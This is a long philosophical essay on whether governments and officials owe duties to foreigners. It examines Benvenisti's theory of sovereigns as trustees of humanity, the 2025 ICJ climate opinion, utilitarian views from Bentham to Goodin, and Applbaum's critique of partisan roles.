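The complaint about equal worth is more serious. Miller, McMahan and Blake all accept that people have equal worth, and each offers a justification for treating foreigners differently. So equal worth means a government needs a good reason to favour its citizens, and it may well have one.

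### What a state would have to do

Benvenisti deliberately keeps the duties he derives small. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes policy, give the people affected a voice in the decision, and accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties apply to legislatures, governments and courts, whether or not other states do the same.

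Outside catastrophes, Benvenisti's minimum makes foreigners' interests a tie-breaker. Suppose that two policies would each bring citizens a gain of 100, but one would cause foreigners a loss of 400 and the other would cause them none. The state must choose the harmless one. If the harmless policy brought citizens only 99, the duty to accommodate would no longer apply, even though citizens would be giving up 1 to spare foreigners a loss of 400. In the formula, any weight *w* above 0 makes the harmless policy the better choice in the first case, but *w* has to be above 1/400, or 0.0025, to do so in the second.

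The premise of common ownership supports such a duty particularly well. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, suggested that people may have introduced ownership on the condition that others could still use owned things when doing so helped those others and did not harm the owner. Benvenisti sees the same idea in the rules that let ships pass through another country's straits.

Even a duty this weak would make a difference, because governments often harm foreigners through carelessness. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching British warships about a minefield in its waters, when a warning would have taken almost no effort.

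It is less clear how far a state must yield when the interests of citizens and foreigners conflict. Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, writes that Benvenisti avoids the question by limiting his proposal to cases that require no sacrifice. Luban overlooks Benvenisti's exception for catastrophes, but Benvenisti's summary of his position gives no threshold for a catastrophe and no limit on the sacrifice required.

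He cites an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff that shows why this matters. Wolff thought that a nation with plenty of grain ought to sell some to a nation whose crops had failed, unless it feared the same disaster itself. But he let the nation with the grain judge the risk. A government that wants to keep its grain can nearly always find a risk, just as one that wanted to keep its vaccine in 2021 could point to the next variant.

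Benvenisti stops at minimal duties because he worries about placing global burdens on states before there are safeguards for the priority they may give their own citizens, or fair ways of sharing the burdens. This worry is sensible, but it is a practical one, so his premises could still support far more than he asks for. If people have equal worth and the earth belongs to all of them, it is hard to see why a state may let foreigners lose 400 to spare its own citizens a loss of 1. Someone who wants to stop at minimal duties needs a separate argument for giving citizens priority, perhaps one of Miller's or Blake's.

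### Being heard and being counted

A duty to hear foreigners is different from a duty to give their interests a particular weight. An official could give each foreigner's interests half the weight of a citizen's without asking any foreigners what they wanted, or she could hold long hearings for them and then make the decision she would have made anyway.

International trade law already requires governments to listen to other countries in some cases. Before restricting food exports, a government must consider the effect on food security in importing countries, give notice, and consult those countries if they ask, under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Agriculture. It may then go ahead with the restriction. Most developing countries are exempt from these duties.

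In the 1990s the United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in a way it approved of. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against it in 1998, partly because exporting countries had no formal opportunity to be heard. The United States changed its procedures, kept the restriction, and won when Malaysia challenged it again. Benvenisti cites the 1998 ruling and the agriculture rules. The final report on his research project, CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, concludes that the law already imposes duties towards outsiders, although the theory behind them goes unacknowledged.

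Hearings are useful even when they don't bind anyone. An official can accommodate foreigners without giving anything up only if she knows what they need, and asking them is often the easiest way to find out. Benvenisti also values voice for a more basic reason. He describes his project as a response to the weakness of individuals who face powerful foreign states and companies, and says that a global redistributive tax would still treat the poor as objects rather than agents. This is a good reason to consult people as well as help them, but consultation isn't enough, since a hearing does little for a family that still has no clean water afterward.

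Nobody can see whether a minister has really considered foreigners' interests, so in practice a court could check only whether she gave notice, listened and published reasons. Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, whose critique Luban summarises, see a general mismatch between fiduciary duty, which requires deliberating in the right way, and international law, which requires only that states comply. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent reply that this account misdescribes fiduciaries.

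McCrudden doubts that the duties are minimal, because they cover every decision that might harm someone abroad. He gives the example of British politicians who talked of defying the European Court of Human Rights over votes for prisoners. If this encouraged governments with much worse records to ignore the court as well, Parliament would have a duty to consider that effect, and McCrudden wonders whether think tanks and retired judges would have the same duty. He is right that duties that are light in each case can add up to a heavy burden across a whole government. The obvious remedy is to require a formal assessment only when the effects abroad are likely to be large, as many countries do for environmental damage.

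### Power over people and effects on people

Criddle and Fox-Decent, both legal scholars, reach duties to outsiders by a different route in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). As Mégret explains in *Preface* (2018), lawyers often treat sovereignty as a fact and then ask how the law can restrain it. Criddle and Fox-Decent put the duty first, so that a state has legitimate authority only because it holds its power for others. Mégret finds three claims in the book:

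- States are fiduciaries for their own populations.
- They have this role because international law gives it to them.
- They also have fiduciary duties to humanity at large.

He considers the claim about a state's own population conventional and the claim about humanity radical.

In their theory, a state owes its basic duty to the people subject to its power, whether or not they are citizens. Britain owes this duty to a Kenyan in a British detention centre, but not to a Kenyan in Nairobi who loses her job because of a British import rule, since Britain affects her but does not govern her. Benvenisti's theory covers both people.

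Luban, who corresponded with both men, says that they assign the role of trustee for humanity at large mainly to international organisations. They extend it to states only in certain contexts, including armed conflict, the detention of foreigners, and the treatment of refugees. In all of these, a state may directly control someone who cannot vote there.

Criddle and Fox-Decent's basic duty therefore reaches fewer foreigners than Benvenisti's, but it can demand more. A government that locks someone up, for example, has to feed him even though food costs money.

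### What the International Court of Justice said

In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The Court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion has legal authority, but it does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case.

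In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice described intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as expressing the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. The Court was therefore describing what present generations owe to later ones, not what states owe to foreigners alive today.

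The Court also gave the principle a limited legal role. It guides the interpretation of existing rules but cannot displace or go beyond them, and it creates no obligation of its own. States must take future generations into account when deciding how to carry out their existing obligations. This resembles Benvenisti's duty to consider, but his duty is also owed to living foreigners and does not depend on another rule. Völkerrechtsblog's *Custom Entrenchment Interpretation* calls the paragraph "jaw-dropping" but notes the same limit. International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) considers the opinion a missed opportunity.

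The Court's findings about harm matter more for the treatment of foreigners. Customary international law, which grows out of the accepted practice of states, requires each state to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court applied this duty to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border, such as a factory polluting a neighbour's river. Each state must cooperate with other states and use the means reasonably available to it, under a strict standard that varies with its capabilities. These customary duties also apply to states outside the climate treaties.

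The Court held that the obligations are *erga omnes*, which means states owe them to the international community as a whole. A state can therefore object to a breach even if it has not been specially injured. But as Jamali explains in *Caution and Silence*, the Court avoided clarifying whether states' human rights obligations extend to people beyond their borders.

A duty to prevent harm can be expensive, since a government may have to close profitable coal plants. In this respect the Court required more than Benvenisti's minimum. But the duty is a negative one, of a kind Miller also accepts. The Court based it on its own earlier decisions and customary law, and did not say that states are trustees for foreigners.

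Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, nevertheless thinks the opinion supports his theory. He reads it as rejecting the idea that sovereigns' responsibilities are purely domestic, placing sovereignty within a wider legal and moral order, and requiring states to have regard for others. He also argues that his theory can settle when states' obligations over greenhouse gases began, a question the Court left open.

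The starting date matters because about 58% of the greenhouse gases that people emitted between the start of industrialisation and 2019 date from before 1990. If the obligations began with the climate convention of 1992, governments broke no rule by allowing those emissions. A trustee's duty would not depend on a treaty, so it could begin earlier, as soon as a government could foresee the harm.

Benvenisti is right that the Court requires states to consider others even where no climate treaty binds them, but the Court did not give his explanation of why they must. Someone who thinks states are trustees only for their citizens, but must not seriously harm their neighbours, could accept everything the Court held.

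### Trusteeship and colonial rule

European powers used the language of trusteeship to justify ruling other peoples, and Benvenisti lists some of the worst examples himself. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, argued that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and that Europeans could therefore settle land he thought its inhabitants did not particularly need. At the Berlin conference of 1885, the governments dividing up Africa professed concern for the "moral and material well-being" of its people. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under foreign rule as a "sacred trust of civilisation".

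Benvenisti replies that colonial trustees went abroad and governed foreigners, whereas his theory asks a state to let foreigners speak when it makes its own decisions. Luban adds that every state is now a trustee as well as a beneficiary, so none is another's ward. Benvenisti also thinks the history of the word "trustee" is a reason to keep it. We demand accounts from trustees because we cannot be sure of them, and he fears that a gentler word such as "stewardship" would make people less suspicious. Luban reports, however, that Benvenisti has suggested "stewardship" to him in conversation.

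These replies work well for the duty to listen, since Britain doesn't govern Kenya by inviting Kenyan farmers to comment on a British import rule. They work less well for the premise that the earth belongs to everyone, because Vattel started from it too. If Brazil holds its forests in trust for humanity, other states may decide that it is managing them badly, and powerful states are the most likely to act on that opinion.

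McCrudden has a related worry. The duties bind Haiti towards the United States as much as they bind the United States towards Haiti, and he suspects paternalism when Benvenisti asks whether old-fashioned sovereignty is still in weak states' best interest. Wolff's grain example presents the same difficulty. If each state judges its own performance, strong states can ignore their duties, but if outsiders judge, weak states are exposed to interference. Benvenisti wants courts and other institutions to review what states do, but that would help only if strong states obeyed them as reliably as weak states did.

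Mégret objects to Criddle and Fox-Decent that if a ruler becomes legitimate by serving the people under its power, a kindly occupier or colonial governor might be legitimate too. But many people would rather have a bad government of their own than a good foreign one, and Mégret imagines them asking, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" Catalans who want independence, for example, won't change their minds because Madrid looks after them well.

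According to Mégret, Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that the problem was colonialism, not its fiduciary structure. Their answer is incomplete, because a theory of trusteeship has to cover who may be the trustee as well as how a trustee should behave. A people's right to govern itself could determine who may be the trustee, and Benvenisti, unlike the colonial powers, makes that right one of his premises.

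### Loyalty to two groups

A trustee is supposed to be loyal, and it is not obvious how an official can be loyal to both citizens and foreigners when the two groups want different things. Luban replies that citizens are part of humanity. He adds that a fiduciary must sometimes sacrifice people's short-term interests for their long-term ones. Citizens' long-term interests, he argues, include those of their grandchildren and require cooperation against war, climate change and pandemics.

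Cooperation against many shared dangers benefits both citizens and foreigners, but an official who cared only about citizens would also cooperate in those cases. The argument does not help when the interests of the two groups remain opposed. Sharing vaccines in 2021 might have saved lives in poorer countries but led to more deaths in rich ones. The people at risk in rich countries are also part of humanity, but that would not have protected them.

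Ordinary trusts suggest a better answer. A man may leave a fund that pays his widow an income for life and then goes to his children. The widow wants investments that pay well now, and the children want ones that will grow. The law allows this arrangement and requires the trustee to be fair to both sides under the terms of the will. But a lawyer cannot represent both sides in a lawsuit, because she has no such terms for dividing what they are fighting over.

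So officials can serve two groups if they know what each is entitled to. Benvenisti holds that states owe foreigners a hearing, any accommodation that involves no loss to the state, and some help in a catastrophe, but may otherwise put their own citizens first. This removes most conflicts, though not those in catastrophes, where the stakes are highest and his terms are vaguest. It also makes foreigners beneficiaries in only a very limited sense, since the children in the example would have good reason to sue a trustee who protected their share only when the widow lost nothing by it.

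### Legislatures that answer only to voters

Elected legislators have little reason to listen to people who cannot vote for them. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* considers how Congress and federal agencies might take foreigners' views and interests into account anyway. Agencies already have to analyse the environmental effects of many projects, though they need not choose the least harmful option. They could prepare an "international impact statement" in the same way. Congressional committees could invite foreign witnesses. According to the post, both are unlikely, partly because many Americans believe that Congress represents only the American people.

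It also argues that Washington already hears from many foreigners, because foreign companies and governments hire lobbyists and campaigning organisations take up other people's causes. This makes Benvenisti's proposal look less radical, but some foreigners would still need it. A cotton farmer in Mali, whose price falls when American subsidies increase the supply, can't get a meeting in Washington as a Japanese carmaker can, and has to hope that his government or a charity will speak for him.

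Kumm questions whether legislators who listen only to their own voters have the authority they claim. He argues that national law, "no matter how democratic", cannot settle by itself whether its effects on outsiders are just, and that states have a duty to help build international law that can. A parliament that decides how much river water to leave for farmers in the country downstream is judging its own case, even if the vote is unanimous.

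This is a good argument for outside review, but a hearing in the upstream parliament would not provide it, because farmers who testified there still could not vote anyone out. Luban points out that international law already denies majorities a right to launch aggressive wars or violate human rights. But he accepts that the wider responsibilities he favours are not yet legal obligations, which leaves open whether officials may act on them against the voters' wishes.

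Officials don't have to win the next election, so they can listen to foreigners much more easily than legislators can. Luban mentions the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that gives citizens of one member country access to information held in another. A civil servant planning a dam can send the plans to people across the border, read their comments and tell her minister what they said. She has then done what Benvenisti's duty to listen requires of her, and the minister still decides whether to build the dam.

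## The view that officials should count everyone's welfare equally

A civil servant who counted everyone's welfare equally would go further than Benvenisti asks. Besides telling her minister what people across the border had said about the dam, she would advise against building it if they stood to lose more than her own country would gain. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, wanted sovereigns to judge their policies in much the same way. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, whoever's happiness it is.

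### Bentham's legislator

In *The Principles of International Law*, written in the late 1780s, Bentham asked what a citizen of the world would aim at if he had to draft a code for all nations, and answered "the common and equal utility of all nations". He then asked whether a legislator for a single nation has the same duty, or whether it would be treason for him to show the moderation we admire in a private person. He also asked whether a sovereign should ever sacrifice his subjects' interests for the advantage of foreigners. "Why not?", he replied, so long as the subjects would have deserved praise for making the sacrifice themselves.

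That condition is weaker than it looks. We may praise a man for giving away his savings and still object if his bank does it for him.

Bentham also appeals to self-interest. He argues that a sovereign who cares only about his own subjects will use foreigners as he uses animals, and they will resist. After meeting enough resistance, Bentham thinks, states will find the course that meets the least, and that course will best serve all nations taken together. So a sovereign's surest way of making his own subjects happy is to act as if he were aiming at everyone's happiness. But how hard people resist depends on their strength as well as on how much they lose, so the course of least resistance will tend to favour strong nations. The case for equal weight therefore has to rest on the moral claim alone.

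Bentham's definitions of national wrongdoing imply a weight *w* of 1. A nation commits a positive offence if it does more harm to foreign nations than good to itself, for example by closing a river to their ships. It commits a negative offence if it refuses foreigners a service, such as help after a disaster, that would do them more good than it would do the nation harm. By this test, a policy that benefits citizens by 100 is wrong if it harms foreigners by 101.

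He adds that a nation should keep a proper regard for its own well-being, but doesn't say how much regard is proper. *Utilitarian International Order* reads this as permission for a nation to depart from arrangements that greatly disadvantage it, and calls his principle "(quasi-) cosmopolitan". The permission is compatible with counting everyone's welfare equally if he meant only that a ruined country can't help anybody, but not if he meant that a nation may refuse a large loss even when others would gain more.

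### Sidgwick on the part and the whole

Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the late Victorian period, thought we should judge a state, like a person, by what it does to the happiness of everyone it affects. He thought a country must give way if its interest conflicts with the interest of the whole. In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), he criticized writers on foreign policy who held that a state has no duties beyond its own long-run interest, calling such statements "essentially immoral".

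Sidgwick still thought a state should usually concentrate on its own members. He quotes the jurist John Austin, who said that people should not habitually neglect what they know accurately to pursue what they know imperfectly. This advice is about how to do the most good and gives citizens no extra weight. Sidgwick also expected real conflicts to be fairly rare. When they did arise, he thought a state had no clear duty to keep a burdensome international rule unless it could reasonably expect other states to keep it too.

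Sidgwick could accept some restrictions on immigration on these terms. He contrasted a national ideal, in which a government promotes the interests of a particular people, with a cosmopolitan one, in which it keeps order in its territory but does not decide who lives there. He called the cosmopolitan ideal "perhaps the ideal of the future", but thought societies needed national feeling for the time being. He would let a state restrict immigration that seriously threatened its cohesion or its political institutions, and he argued that this was in the interest of humanity at large.

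So an official who gives foreigners a weight of 1 need not favour open borders. But Sidgwick counts only the harm that heavy immigration might do to the receiving country and leaves out what the people turned away would lose. If everyone's welfare counts equally, that loss belongs in the calculation, and it might be the largest item.

### Distance and nationality

The best-known modern argument for equal concern begins with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), says that a passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death. The principle behind this judgment doesn't depend on distance. If we ought to save a neighbour's child ten yards away, we also ought to save a stranger in Bengal when we can do it just as easily.

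Singer's cautious version of the principle requires us to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. His demanding version, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* presents as his core argument, requires us to prevent it unless we would sacrifice something "of comparable moral importance". The cautious version is compatible with a low *w*, since saving a life matters more than keeping one's trousers clean even if a foreigner counts for a hundredth as much as a citizen. Only the demanding version comes close to giving foreigners equal weight, and it requires us to prevent bad things, not to make comfortable foreigners more comfortable.

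Three decades later, in *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had disputed the point about distance itself. Distance can make us less certain that our help will arrive, but that is a reason to check whether it does. His critics had instead objected that we owe more to family, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers.

Singer replies that the strength of this feeling proves little, because people once found it just as obvious that they owed more to members of their own race. He proposes that we accept a special duty only if we can justify it from an impartial point of view. He thinks parents' partiality passes this test, because trying to suppress it causes misery and children usually do better with loving parents than with paid carers. The more radical of the early Israeli kibbutzim, or socialist collectives, raised children communally and discouraged parents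 from showing special love for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their sleeping children. Racial partiality fails the test because it has done enormous harm and little good, and because people can unlearn it.

Fellow citizenship falls between the two. Like race, it is not a bond found in every culture, and governments have used it to justify terrible wars. But it also supports courts and welfare states. On Singer's test, officials may favour citizens only as far as this is needed to secure such benefits. A defender of special duties can object that the test assumes what Singer needs to prove, which is that every loyalty needs an impartial justification. McMahan and Scheffler think that some relationships give us reasons directly, though this is more plausible for motherhood than for public office.

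### Favouring one's country and favouring one's child

Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher at Yale, starts from a rule that most people already accept. In Pogge (2024), in *Política interna mundial*|

Pogge gives the example of a mother who runs a school. At home she may put her son first, but at work she may not give extra weight to his wish for good marks. The same is true if she awards public contracts. Pogge thinks it is true even when she votes, so she should not oppose help for girls merely because her own children are boys. Societies took centuries to learn this impartiality, and those that did gained an advantage over those in which officials gave jobs to their relatives.

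Yet most people expect officials who write or apply international rules to favour their own country. Pogge calls this "national nepotism". He notes that the American government works hard to keep an American at the head of the World Bank, whereas Texans make little effort to get a Texan into the White House. Texans know that a president from Texas will not, or cannot, do much for Texas, but everyone expects the Bank's president to look after American interests. Pogge asks why an official may bend global rules for her nation when citizens condemn officials who bend national rules for their family or region.

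The strongest objection to this view is that officials hold their power on behalf of the people who gave it to them. The head of a school holds her power on behalf of all its pupils, so she betrays the others if she raises her son's marks. But a British trade negotiator holds hers on behalf of Britain. If she wins a better deal for Britain at Kenya's expense, she has done what Britain sent her to do, and Kenya has its own negotiator. Domestic politics also allows this kind of loyalty, as when senators from Texas openly seek federal money for their state and voters there reward them for it.

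Blake and Nagel could add their arguments from coercive law. Pogge objects that these arguments can't explain why the rulers of a caste society owe its members equal treatment, since those rulers don't claim to govern for everyone's benefit. Abizadeh made a similar objection with his example of the tyrant. Pogge's objection is stronger against Nagel than against Blake, because a caste society still coerces all its members.

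The argument about who appointed the official works for the trade negotiator, but not for the president of the World Bank or a judge in a trade dispute. The president and the judge hold their power on behalf of many countries, so if they favour their own, they are doing what the head of the school did. The rules the negotiator helps to write will also bind people whose governments had little bargaining power. That is a reason to limit what she may demand, but not to make her count Kenyans' and Britons' welfare equally.

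Pogge lets officials put their own state first to a considerable extent, provided that they don't distort the rules under which states compete, just as a football club may try to win every match but may not rewrite the offside rule to suit its strikers. So his *w* is 1 for making and applying global rules and lower for acting within them. He has also defended a weaker standard, on which the people who write global rules may favour their compatriots once those rules reliably fulfil human rights as far as possible. A national negotiator could meet this standard while still representing her country.

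### Why calculation suits an office

Many people find utilitarianism repellent as a guide to private life. Few would want a husband who works out whether a kind word will produce more happiness than anything else he could do with his time. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), largely accepts this complaint, but argues that the same features that make the doctrine unattractive in private life make it suitable for public officials.

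Officials should be impersonal, even though critics object to this in utilitarians. A minister who fed her own children first in a famine relief programme would be corrupt, and Goodin thinks that "Public servants must not play favorites." Officials should also calculate, though critics call utilitarians cold for doing so. Among friends we prefer kindness that comes from the heart, but an official who acts without working out the consequences is irresponsible. Goodin cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's remark that the worst thing about the British and French attack on Suez in 1956 was that the two governments acted so unthinkingly. The worry that constant calculation would leave no room for love or friendship has less force for officials, who can stop calculating when they go home.

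Officials also have to make general rules, since they know a lot about averages and little about individuals. A seat-belt law will kill a few people by trapping them in burning cars when they would otherwise have been thrown clear. But nobody can tell in advance who they will be, and the law saves far more people than it kills. Goodin uses the need for general rules to answer the objection that a utilitarian official would frame an innocent man to calm a mob. If officials did so as a matter of policy, he argues, people would find out, and everyone would fear being next.

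These arguments make a good case for impartial calculation, but they leave open whose welfare should be counted. A British minister who treats every Briton alike and ignores everyone else is still impartial among the people she serves. To include foreigners, Goodin needs the further utilitarian claim that happiness matters equally wherever it occurs. This gap is more obvious in his later article. *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin 1998) derives the duty to be utilitarian partly from public roles, including those of citizen and voter. If the duty comes with a British office, it is natural to think that it is owed to the British. Goodin himself explains that duties to compatriots may each be an assigned share of a duty owed to everyone.

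### Aiming at global welfare or following partial rules

Two officials can both count foreigners' welfare as much as citizens' and still do their jobs very differently. One tries to do the most good in the world with every decision. If she runs a pension scheme and sees that the money would do more good in Niger, she tries to send it there. The other pays British pensions to British pensioners, because she thinks people everywhere will be better off if pension officials stick to their task.

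An official who always spends money at home may do more good than one who judges each case, even if everyone's welfare counts equally. Suppose spending abroad looks better in ten decisions, but is actually better by 10 units of welfare in four of them and worse by 10 in the other six. An official who trusts her judgment spends abroad all ten times and produces 20 fewer units than one who always spends at home, even though the second official chooses wrongly in four cases.

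If the official can recognise some of the four good cases in advance, however, she should adopt a rule with an exception for them. Disaster relief is a likely example. Goodin would also allow officials to break a generally good rule if keeping it would have grievous consequences. So an official who follows partial rules for impartial reasons must be open to checks on whether those rules still work. Without such checks, she will act just like an official who gives foreigners no weight, even though her reasons are impartial.

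### The sacrifices that equal weight requires

The most obvious objection is that equal weight demands too much. In 2006 income per head was about 167 times as high in Sweden as in Niger. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, a dollar would have done 167 times as much good in Niger. A Swedish government that counted everyone equally would have had to keep giving until its own people were much poorer, unless the money was being wasted or the transfers were damaging Sweden's economy. Rejecting equality does not by itself avoid the problem, because on the same assumption the first dollars would have done more weighted good in Niger for any *w* (the weight on a foreigner's welfare relative to a citizen's) above about 0.006.

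Goodin replies that much of the burden on conscientious individuals comes from other people's failure to help. Suppose 100 equally rich households could relieve a famine for £1,000. If only five volunteer, each must pay £200, but if the government taxes all of them equally, each pays £10. Officials can therefore do a great deal of good without demanding a large sacrifice from anyone. Goodin adds that a society, unlike a person, has no mind that can break under the strain. He also argues that when a tragedy is severe enough, we should expect the rich to share in it.

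Taxation spreads the cost among Swedes, but no world government can make other rich countries pay their share. Goodin proposes enforcing the duty internationally, but that does little to help a finance minister today. Sidgwick's point about reciprocity doesn't excuse her from the duty, because it makes sense for rules that work only if most states keep them, and food relieves hunger even if no other country sends any.

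The demand is hardest to accept when meeting it would lead to citizens' deaths, as in the model of pooled Covid-19 vaccines. An official in a rich country who gave foreigners a weight of 1 and believed the model would have had to send the doses, knowing that many of her own citizens would die as a result. Goodin's reply about coordination gives no reason to expect fewer of these deaths. Someone who holds this view has to accept that the official should have sent the doses, or find evidence that keeping them would have done more good in the long run.

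### Ignorance of distant conditions

Austin's point about knowledge is a serious objection to officials who try to improve places they don't understand. Sidgwick, for example, insisted that everyone's happiness counts equally, but he was badly wrong about what would be good for people. He thought conquest could be justified in humanity's interest as a way of replacing a lower civilisation with a higher one.

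But ignorance is a reason for an official to lower her estimate of a policy's benefits, not the weight she gives to the welfare of the people it affects. If a project abroad would produce 20 units of benefit but has only a one in five chance of working, its expected benefit is 4, which is more than the 1 unit the money would produce at home. If its chance of working is one in fifty, the expected benefit is 0.4 and she should spend the money at home. She can also learn more by asking the people concerned or paying for a trial, and should then revise her estimate. With a low *w*, she would still discount the benefit even after learning that the project worked.

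### Trust at home

People may be less willing to pay taxes or obey officials if they suspect those officials care no more about them than about anyone else. The state would then work less well, and might end up helping fewer people abroad too. People were still repeating O'Donnell's remark almost fifteen years later, which suggests that they care whether officials put them first, although it doesn't show that they trusted the Treasury less.

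An official could try to avoid the problem by keeping quiet. In a passage reproduced in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), Sidgwick accepted that it may sometimes be right to do in secret "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He admitted that most people would find this repugnant. Goodin thinks secrecy is usually a mistake even on utilitarian grounds. Officials might be able to keep a particular secret, but hiding that they keep secrets is much harder, and once the public knows that, it can't rely on any of the rules.

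The better reply is to count trust among the consequences. If favouring citizens in some matters keeps a state working, and the state does more good as a result, an official who gives everyone equal weight should favour citizens in those matters, and can say so publicly. She can tell a pensioner in Birmingham that his pension is safe because the world does better when governments keep such promises. He may not find that very reassuring, since his pension would be less safe if that were not true.

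Trust at home can also suffer when a state treats foreigners badly. Sidgwick argued in *Public Morality* that if states may ignore truthfulness, justice and good faith in dealing with each other, parties and classes will claim the same freedom in their own conflicts. A government that is used to deceiving its allies may find it easier to deceive its parliament. This is a good reason for officials to be honest with foreigners, but they could be scrupulously honest with foreigners while giving very little weight to their welfare.

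## Whether serving a client changes what an official may do to others

Many people would remind a utilitarian official that she works for her own citizens. Kennan compared a government to an attorney with a client, and Sailer compared it to managers with shareholders. Attorneys and managers put their clients and shareholders first, but they still have duties to everyone else. If these comparisons are good, officials should have such duties too, and we may learn which ones by looking at other jobs.

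### The transfer argument

On the usual democratic account, officials have power because citizens gave it to them. This suggests a simple argument against using that power to hurt people abroad:

1. An official who acts for citizens has only the permissions they have given her.
2. Citizens may not seriously harm innocent foreigners merely to make themselves better off.
3. Nobody can give someone else a permission they don't have themselves.
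4. So an official may not seriously harm innocent foreigners merely to make citizens better off.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) imagines two neighbouring places, Badland and Roland. In Badland, everyone is selfish. People sell each other worthless paintings, dump poison near each other's homes and refuse to repay their debts. In Roland, everyone has a trustee to manage their affairs and serves as a trustee for someone else. The trustees sell the same paintings, lobby for permission to dump the same poison, and use the courts to escape the same debts. The victims are no better off than in Badland, but the people of Roland are proud of doing their duty. Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands. He argues that the trustees can't justify themselves by saying they promised to serve their clients, since a contract killer has also made a promise,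 and a promise to wrong someone has no moral force.

The argument leaves room for some partiality towards citizens. Citizens may defend themselves against an attack, so they can authorise soldiers to do it for them. A citizen may also outbid a foreigner for a house without asking who needs it more, so the argument gives officials no reason to count foreigners' welfare equally with citizens'. The argument also does not settle whether an official may harm a few foreigners to save many citizens' lives, because people disagree about whether a private person may harm a few people to save many.

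The argument's weakest premise is that officials have only the permissions citizens gave them. A judge may imprison a man, though his neighbours may not. Locke would have said that the neighbours originally had a right to punish him and gave it up to the state. Someone who doubts this can say instead that private punishment is wrong largely because victims are biased, and that handing the case to a judge who knows neither party removes the bias. This explains how a state can gain permissions that its citizens lack, but it doesn't justify a minister in harming foreigners for her citizens' benefit. A British minister's job in a dispute between Britons and Kenyans is to take the Britons' side, so handing the dispute to her does not remove their bias.

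### Permissions that come with a job

A better reply to the transfer argument is that some partisan jobs also seem to create new permissions. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about her client's confession and may cross-examine a truthful witness so that the jury doubts him. Her client can't have given her the second permission, since he has no general right to make honest people look like liars. *The adversary system excuse* (Luban, 2009) opens with a lawyer's statement of this view, that "the lawyer is a technician" whose job is to protect the client. An official might similarly say that her job is to protect the nation.

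One defence of the lawyer is that she is engaged in zealous advocacy, not deception. Applbaum replies that her conduct is both. Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows Applbaum's example of a batter who hits a ball through a neighbour's window. The rules of baseball count this as a home run and don't mention windows, but the batter still has to pay for the glass. Applbaum also invents acidball, which adds to baseball a rule that dissolves the players' ordinary legal obligations. A batter can't get out of paying by announcing that he was playing acidball. Similarly, a minister who floods a farm across the border has still flooded it, even if she describes it as water policy.

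Luban thinks that people keep their ordinary moral obligations when they become lawyers. Two of his critics, Bradley Wendel and Norman Spaulding, disagree. Wendel wants to derive lawyers' ethics from the purposes of the legal system, as some philosophers derive politicians' ethics from the nature of politics. Spaulding thinks ordinary morality is too vague and contested to replace professional rules. His worry applies to officials too, since two civil servants may sincerely disagree about how much aid Britain owes. Luban accepts that ordinary morality may give no definite answer in hard cases. But we don't need a complete moral theory to know that an official shouldn't poison a village to lower the price of copper.

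### A judge, rules and an advocate for the other side

Defenders of partisan roles usually argue that everyone's partisan efforts together produce a good result. Applbaum distinguishes three versions of this claim. The strongest is that things go best when everyone takes a side. A more cautious version, which people often apply to soldiers and lawyers, is that if some people take sides, it is best that everyone does. The weakest is that good institutions can neutralise the damage partisans do. Anyone who makes such a claim has to explain how partisan efforts produce a good result and show that the conditions for this exist.

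In a trial, these conditions include a neutral judge, rules for both sides, and an advocate for each. Without a judge, the stronger side would get its way. Without rules, the lawyers could bribe witnesses, and if only one side had an advocate, the judge would hear only half the case.

World politics meets these conditions only in some areas. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council may enforce the Court's judgments, but any of its five permanent members can veto enforcement. The WTO's appeals body, which ruled on the shrimp ban, became unable to take new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. There are many international rules, but governments often interpret them for themselves. And as Goodin pointed out, refugees have no state to speak for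 them.

What an official may do to others should depend on where she is working. A government lawyer before an international court may argue one side as hard as she can, and a trade negotiator may do the same if her opponents are strong enough to refuse a bad deal. A border officer who turns away an asylum seeker without a hearing acts as both advocate and judge, and she can't defend herself by saying that someone else will speak for him.

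Applbaum thinks the most promising defence of hard tactics is fair play. People who willingly benefit from a practice may have to put up with others who follow its rules. A trade minister who exaggerates how little she needs a deal can offer this defence to other trade ministers, who do the same and gain from being able to. It fails for a farmer whose land her government floods, because he never took part in the practice and gets nothing from it.

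Even where all the conditions hold, a good system doesn't justify everything its members do. Applbaum points out that a society may benefit from having many conflicting beliefs, but that this gives nobody a reason to spread a story he knows to be false. An advocate's role also doesn't permit anything beyond advocacy. A lawyer may argue that her client owns a disputed field, but she may not burn the neighbour's crops to make him settle. Most of the serious harm that governments do to foreigners is more like burning crops than making an argument.

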